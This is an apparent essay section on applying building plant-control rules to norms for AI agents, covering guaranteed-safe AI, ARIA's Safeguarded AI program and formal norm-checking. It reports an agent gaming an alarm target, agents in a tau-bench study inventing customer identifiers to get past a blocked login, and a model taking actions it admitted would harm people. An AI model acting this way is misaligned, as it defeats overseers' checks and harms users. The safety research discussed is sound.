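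A second document, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, followed in spring 2026 and deals specifically with agents. The US National Security Agency describes it as a guide to the risks of agents in critical infrastructure, including defense (NSA 2026). CISA (2026) names three of those risks: agents gaining more access than intended, unexpected behavior, and gaps in accountability. A plant owner can narrow the accountability gaps by recording who approved each point that an agent may write to.

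## Which lessons carry over to norms for AI agents in general

An agent that answers a company's email or helps run a hospital ward also works under norms, meaning rules about what it must, may or must not do. Plant control is an attractive model for such norms because it divides the work among people who can check each other. A committee or designer writes the rules and is accountable for them. Facts about the site, such as whether an air handler has a heating coil, determine which rules apply. A programmer turns the rules into a program, and someone else, the commissioning agent, tests it.

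This arrangement leaves a record that outsiders can inspect. Because ASHRAE had published the equations in Guideline 36's fault rules, anyone could have found the reversed signs with simple arithmetic. People outside a company can't check norms in a private prompt this way.

Real buildings often fall short of the model. Half the commissioning agents Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed didn't test the controls that the energy code requires. The model also relies on conditions that are easier to meet in a plant than in an office or a hospital.

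### Words that no sensor measures

Plant rules mostly refer to temperatures, pressures and valve positions. Where the original text is vague, somebody picks a number. For example, "comfortable" becomes 21 to 24 °C, and an occupant who disagrees can dispute that range.

Many other norms depend on words such as "reasonable" or "harmful". *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) observes that engineers routinely write safety specifications for automatic controllers, but that this gets harder as the setting becomes more open-ended. Its example is a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about borderline cases. Forbidding only advice that the chatbot *believes* to be harmful doesn't help much, because nobody can reliably read a model's beliefs.

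One option is to replace a rule that software can't check with a stricter one that it can. Instead of "send no harmful email", a company could require approval for every email to an outside address. Software can easily enforce this, but the rule will also delay a lot of harmless email.

A formal rule can also use a trained classifier, for example by requiring the program to hold a message for review if the classifier rates it as harmful. An engineer can prove that the program always does this, but the proof doesn't cover the classifier's mistakes, just as a proof about a heater program doesn't cover a faulty thermometer. A technician can check a thermometer against a more accurate one, but there is no reference instrument for harm.

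A rule for the whole system can also be easier to write than rules for its parts. Dalrymple and colleagues note that engineers can define safety for a self-driving car even though they can't define correct behavior for its object-recognition component.

### Facts that nobody can list

A semantic model can list a building's fans and sensors, and a technician can check them in person. But if a man phones a hospital and asks an agent for his sister's test results, the right norm may depend on whether she has consented, whether she is well enough to decide, whether this is an emergency, and whether the caller is really her brother. Some of these facts are in the records, others are in a nurse's memory, and several could change by the afternoon.

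When a room has no carbon dioxide sensor, the controller assumes how many people are in it and keeps running. A hospital agent that assumed consent would break the rule requiring consent just by making that assumption. Its norms therefore have to specify what to do when a fact is unknown, which will usually be to refuse or to ask someone.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest something similar for self-driving cars. The car follows a full set of rules in the situations its designers described, and monitors check whether the designers' assumptions still hold. Outside those situations, a backup system keeps the car to a smaller core set of rules. The hospital's core set might contain little more than "share nothing and pass the call to a person". This is safe, but if most calls end that way, the hospital has paid for a system that mostly forwards calls.

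Some of the relevant facts can still go on a list, such as who works on the ward, which patient numbers exist, and what each staff member may see. Norms that depend only on these facts most resemble plant rules.

### Which norm wins

Plant rules conflict too, and a control program often settles the conflict through the order of its blocks. Suppose one block caps the outdoor air at 20 percent to save energy, and the next raises it to at least 30 percent for ventilation. The outdoor air ends up at 30 percent. If the contractor swaps the blocks, it ends up at 20, and the contractor may not realize that the swap changed which rule takes priority.

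An agent that plans its own actions needs an explicit order. Say an owner ranks safety first, then ventilation, comfort and energy. Ventilation comes before comfort because people complain about a cold room but may not notice stale air. In this invented example, it is −20 °C outdoors, the return air is at 20 °C, and the heating coil can warm the air by at most 15 °C. The four rules are:

1. **Safety:** the mixed air must be at least 4 °C, so that the coils don't freeze.
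2. **Ventilation:** at least 30 percent of the air must come from outdoors.
3. **Comfort:** the supply air must be at least 25 °C to keep the rooms warm.
4. **Energy:** the coil should warm the air by no more than 10 °C.

| Outdoor air | Mixed air | Supply air | Safety | Ventilation | Comfort | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8 °C | 23 °C | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| 25% | 10 °C | 25 °C | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
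| 10% | 16 °C | 25 °C | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |

An agent that minimized the number of violations would choose 10 percent outdoor air, which breaks only one rule. Under the owner's ranking, it has to choose 30 percent and let the rooms cool. At −35 °C outdoors, 30 percent would bring the mixed air down to 3.5 °C, so the safety rule would take priority over the ventilation rule.

Many engineers would probably prefer 25 percent, which keeps the rooms warm with slightly less fresh air. A strict ranking can't produce this compromise, because no gain in comfort makes up for any shortfall in ventilation. The owner would have to write it into the ventilation rule, for example by allowing 25 percent for up to two hours in extreme cold. Writing such exceptions is most of the work of setting priorities.

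For cars, Dalrymple and colleagues propose a "rulebook", an earlier idea of Censi and others. A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of precedence, and a rule can include a measure of how badly an action breaks it. The order may leave some pairs of rules unranked. This accurately reflects cases where nobody has decided which rule takes precedence, but it gives no guidance to an agent that has to break one of the two.

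Written principles for language models have the same gap. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) point out that when a model is trained on such principles using Constitutional AI, two principles may conflict, and the model can't prove that it complies with either. They also warn that norms taken from company policies may protect the business while harming its users. Whoever ranks the principles decides who loses out when they conflict, so that person should be accountable.

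### Keeping to the wording and defeating the purpose

An agent that searches for the highest-scoring plan will exploit a badly worded rule whenever doing so raises the score, whereas an ordinary control program does so only by accident.

The 30-minute delay on Guideline 36's alarms can hide a leaking valve in an air handler that keeps switching between heating and free cooling. An agent given a target of few alarms could discover this and keep the air handler switching, which would leave the alarm list empty while the valve still leaked.

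Dalrymple and colleagues connect this problem with Goodhart's law, often stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...". A proxy can track what people care about in normal conditions and stop tracking it once a system optimizes for the proxy. The better the agent is at planning, the more accurate the specification has to be.

They also require that a system be able to satisfy its safety specification completely, which relieves the pressure to keep optimizing. A system can completely satisfy "keep the room between 21 and 24 °C" but not "use as little energy as possible."

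A limit of this kind can still fail if the agent also has an open-ended goal. An agent told to minimize energy use while keeping the thermostat reading at 21 °C can save energy by heating only the corner where the thermostat is and letting the rest of the room cool. Giving the agent an energy budget instead of a goal to minimize use would remove some of this incentive. A second thermometer elsewhere in the room, with readings the agent never receives, would show that the rest of the room is cold.

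### The proposal for guaranteed safety

Dalrymple and colleagues want AI systems in safety-critical uses to come with a quantitative guarantee, comparable to what regulators expect of aircraft and nuclear plants. Tests alone can't provide one, they argue, because testers may miss a serious failure and conditions change after deployment. Their proposal has three parts:

- A **world model** describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world, including what the modelers are unsure about.
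- A **safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, showing that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

For an agent that runs an air handler, the world model would cover the building and its weather. The specification might require the chance of a frozen coil to stay below one in 10,000 per winter. The verifier would check the agent's plan against the world model and the specification.

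The paper ranks the possible versions of each part by how much safety they would provide. At the top level for world models, no model is needed because the specification holds in every possible world. The proof that a heater never runs without its fan comes close to this, since it allows the inputs to take any value. Requirements about comfort and harm need a model because they depend on what happens in the building or to the person. Verifiers are ranked from 0 to 10, with strong guarantees starting at 8. A standard set of tests, such as the draft conformance test for Guideline 36 programs, ranks at 2.

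Dalrymple and colleagues raise the main objections themselves. The most serious is that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough. They have three replies.

Their first reply is that the guarantee can take the model's uncertainty into account. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that the verifier has proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with probability of at least

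(1 − ε)ⁿ

A guarantee can weaken quickly over time. An agent that acts every five minutes takes 288 steps a day. With ε at 0.001, the guarantee is 75 percent for one day and only 13 percent for a week. The plant would probably do better, since many model errors are harmless, but no owner would accept a 13 percent guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a limited period and verifying it again before the next. This makes each proof easier and gives engineers a chance to correct the model between periods.

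The paper's second reply is that an AI system able to carry out dangerous plans reliably must be predicting the world well, so good models must be possible. This reply is weakened by the fact that the predictions may come from a network that no auditor can read. The paper concedes that an accurate model of human behavior may not be readable. It suggests using a model that allows people a range of behaviors and proving safety for all of them. If the model lets occupants open any window at any time, it might still be possible to prove that coils won't freeze, but almost certainly not that occupants will be comfortable.

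The third reply is the best. Every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and in a world model they are at least written down, so a regulator can challenge them.

Another objection is that nobody can write good enough specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that most other approaches need specifications too, and that AI can help by proposing them, criticizing them and finding cases where two versions conflict. This help is real but limited. In Kim and colleagues' gripper task, a model made the same misreading in both the program and the properties meant to check it.

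The last objection is that proofs take too much expert labor. The reply is that AI can write the proofs and a small trusted program can check each one. Later progress in AI has supported this reply more clearly than the others.

### What the funded work has produced

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backed a research program based on these ideas with £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. Dalrymple was the program's first director. The original plan of early 2024 aimed to show frontier AI working in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a verifying "gatekeeper".

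Both aims have changed. ARIA was about to choose a team to train specialized AI for this work when it canceled that part of the program. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025), Dalrymple explains that general models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire many of the needed skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million to open-source tools for writing, storing and checking specifications and proofs.

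In May 2026, Nora Ammann, who had taken over as director, published a new plan. In *Safeguarded AI*, she considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The program now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections between parts of power grids and water systems. Industrial process control is listed as a possible later application.

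Ammann's plan describes aims and funded work rather than finished applications, and the program ends in late 2027. The plan therefore provides little evidence yet that the approach works outside software. ARIA chose cybersecurity because the need is urgent and results come quickly. Specifications in that field can also refer to programs and data, which are much easier to define than harm.

Getting the specifications right is still the harder part. Ammann expects that as AI does more of the proving, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to understand and audit. ARIA has funded six teams to work on governance questions, including how specifications can reflect society's values.

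### Norms that software can already check

Dantas and colleagues review 38 studies of language model agents, published from 2022 to May 2026, on writing norms formally, checking them and enforcing them. (Dantas and Cordeiro, two of the survey's authors, also built the ESBMC-PLC tools.) The norms that researchers have made checkable look a lot like plant interlocks. A typical one is

G (¬authenticated → ¬access)

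G means "at every step", so the formula forbids access to data whenever the user has not logged in. It refers to events that the software records, and checking it requires no judgment about harm.

The survey compares seven checking systems by the kinds of norm they cover. Five were fully evaluated on the order of actions, and rules about calling tools were nearly as well covered. None was more than partially evaluated on whether an identifier supplied by the agent is genuine, or on several agents working together. A register of valid identifiers would solve much of the identifier problem, but none of the seven systems includes one.

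Norms about human approval can also be checked when the workflow is fixed in advance. Of 18 agent workflows checked with a tool called AgentProof, 55 percent failed a policy requiring a person's approval. The tool takes less than a second even for large workflows. But most agents decide on each step as they go, so they have no complete workflow to check beforehand.

How well enforcement works depends heavily on what happens after a refusal. In one study on τ-bench's customer service tasks, a checker blocked up to 94 percent of the actions that broke the rules. Yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both correctly and safely. They often made up customer identifiers to get past a blocked login, then tried others when the checker rejected those.

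The Agent-C system instead has the model generate a permitted action in place of a forbidden one. With GPT-5, it raised compliance from 84 to 100 percent and the share of tasks completed from 66 to 71 percent. The study with the poor result used two small open models, so the method may not explain the whole difference. But a checker that leads the model to a permitted action is clearly more useful than one that only refuses.

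Translating norms from prose into a formal language is still error-prone. When GPT-4o translated planning problems, 96 percent of its translations followed the language's rules, but only 25 percent meant the same as the text. The best specially trained model reached 34 percent. In a separate test on temporal logic, accuracy was 44 percent when the model worked alone and 86 percent when a person could clarify the meaning. Newer models should do much better than these older ones, but some of the controller code they wrote was also valid but incorrect. Clarification from a person who knows the norm's purpose should help any model.

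All these figures are provisional. Dantas and colleagues gave their lowest certainty rating to seven of the field's nine main claims, usually because only one study supports the claim. Only one reviewer selected the studies, and a later check found ten eligible ones that the search had missed.

### Knowing a norm and following it

A conventional controller acts by running the program that contains its rules, but a language model may be able to state a norm perfectly and still act against it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that in simulated tests for the UK AI Security Institute, a model frequently took actions that it said would harm real people when asked about them directly.

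An owner therefore needs two tests. In the first, the agent reads a description of a situation and names the norms that apply. In the second, the agent works in that situation, and software checks the log of its actions. If the agent fails the first test, clearer rules or better information about the site may help. If it passes the first but fails the second, rewriting the rules is unlikely to be enough, and the owner should limit what the agent can do.
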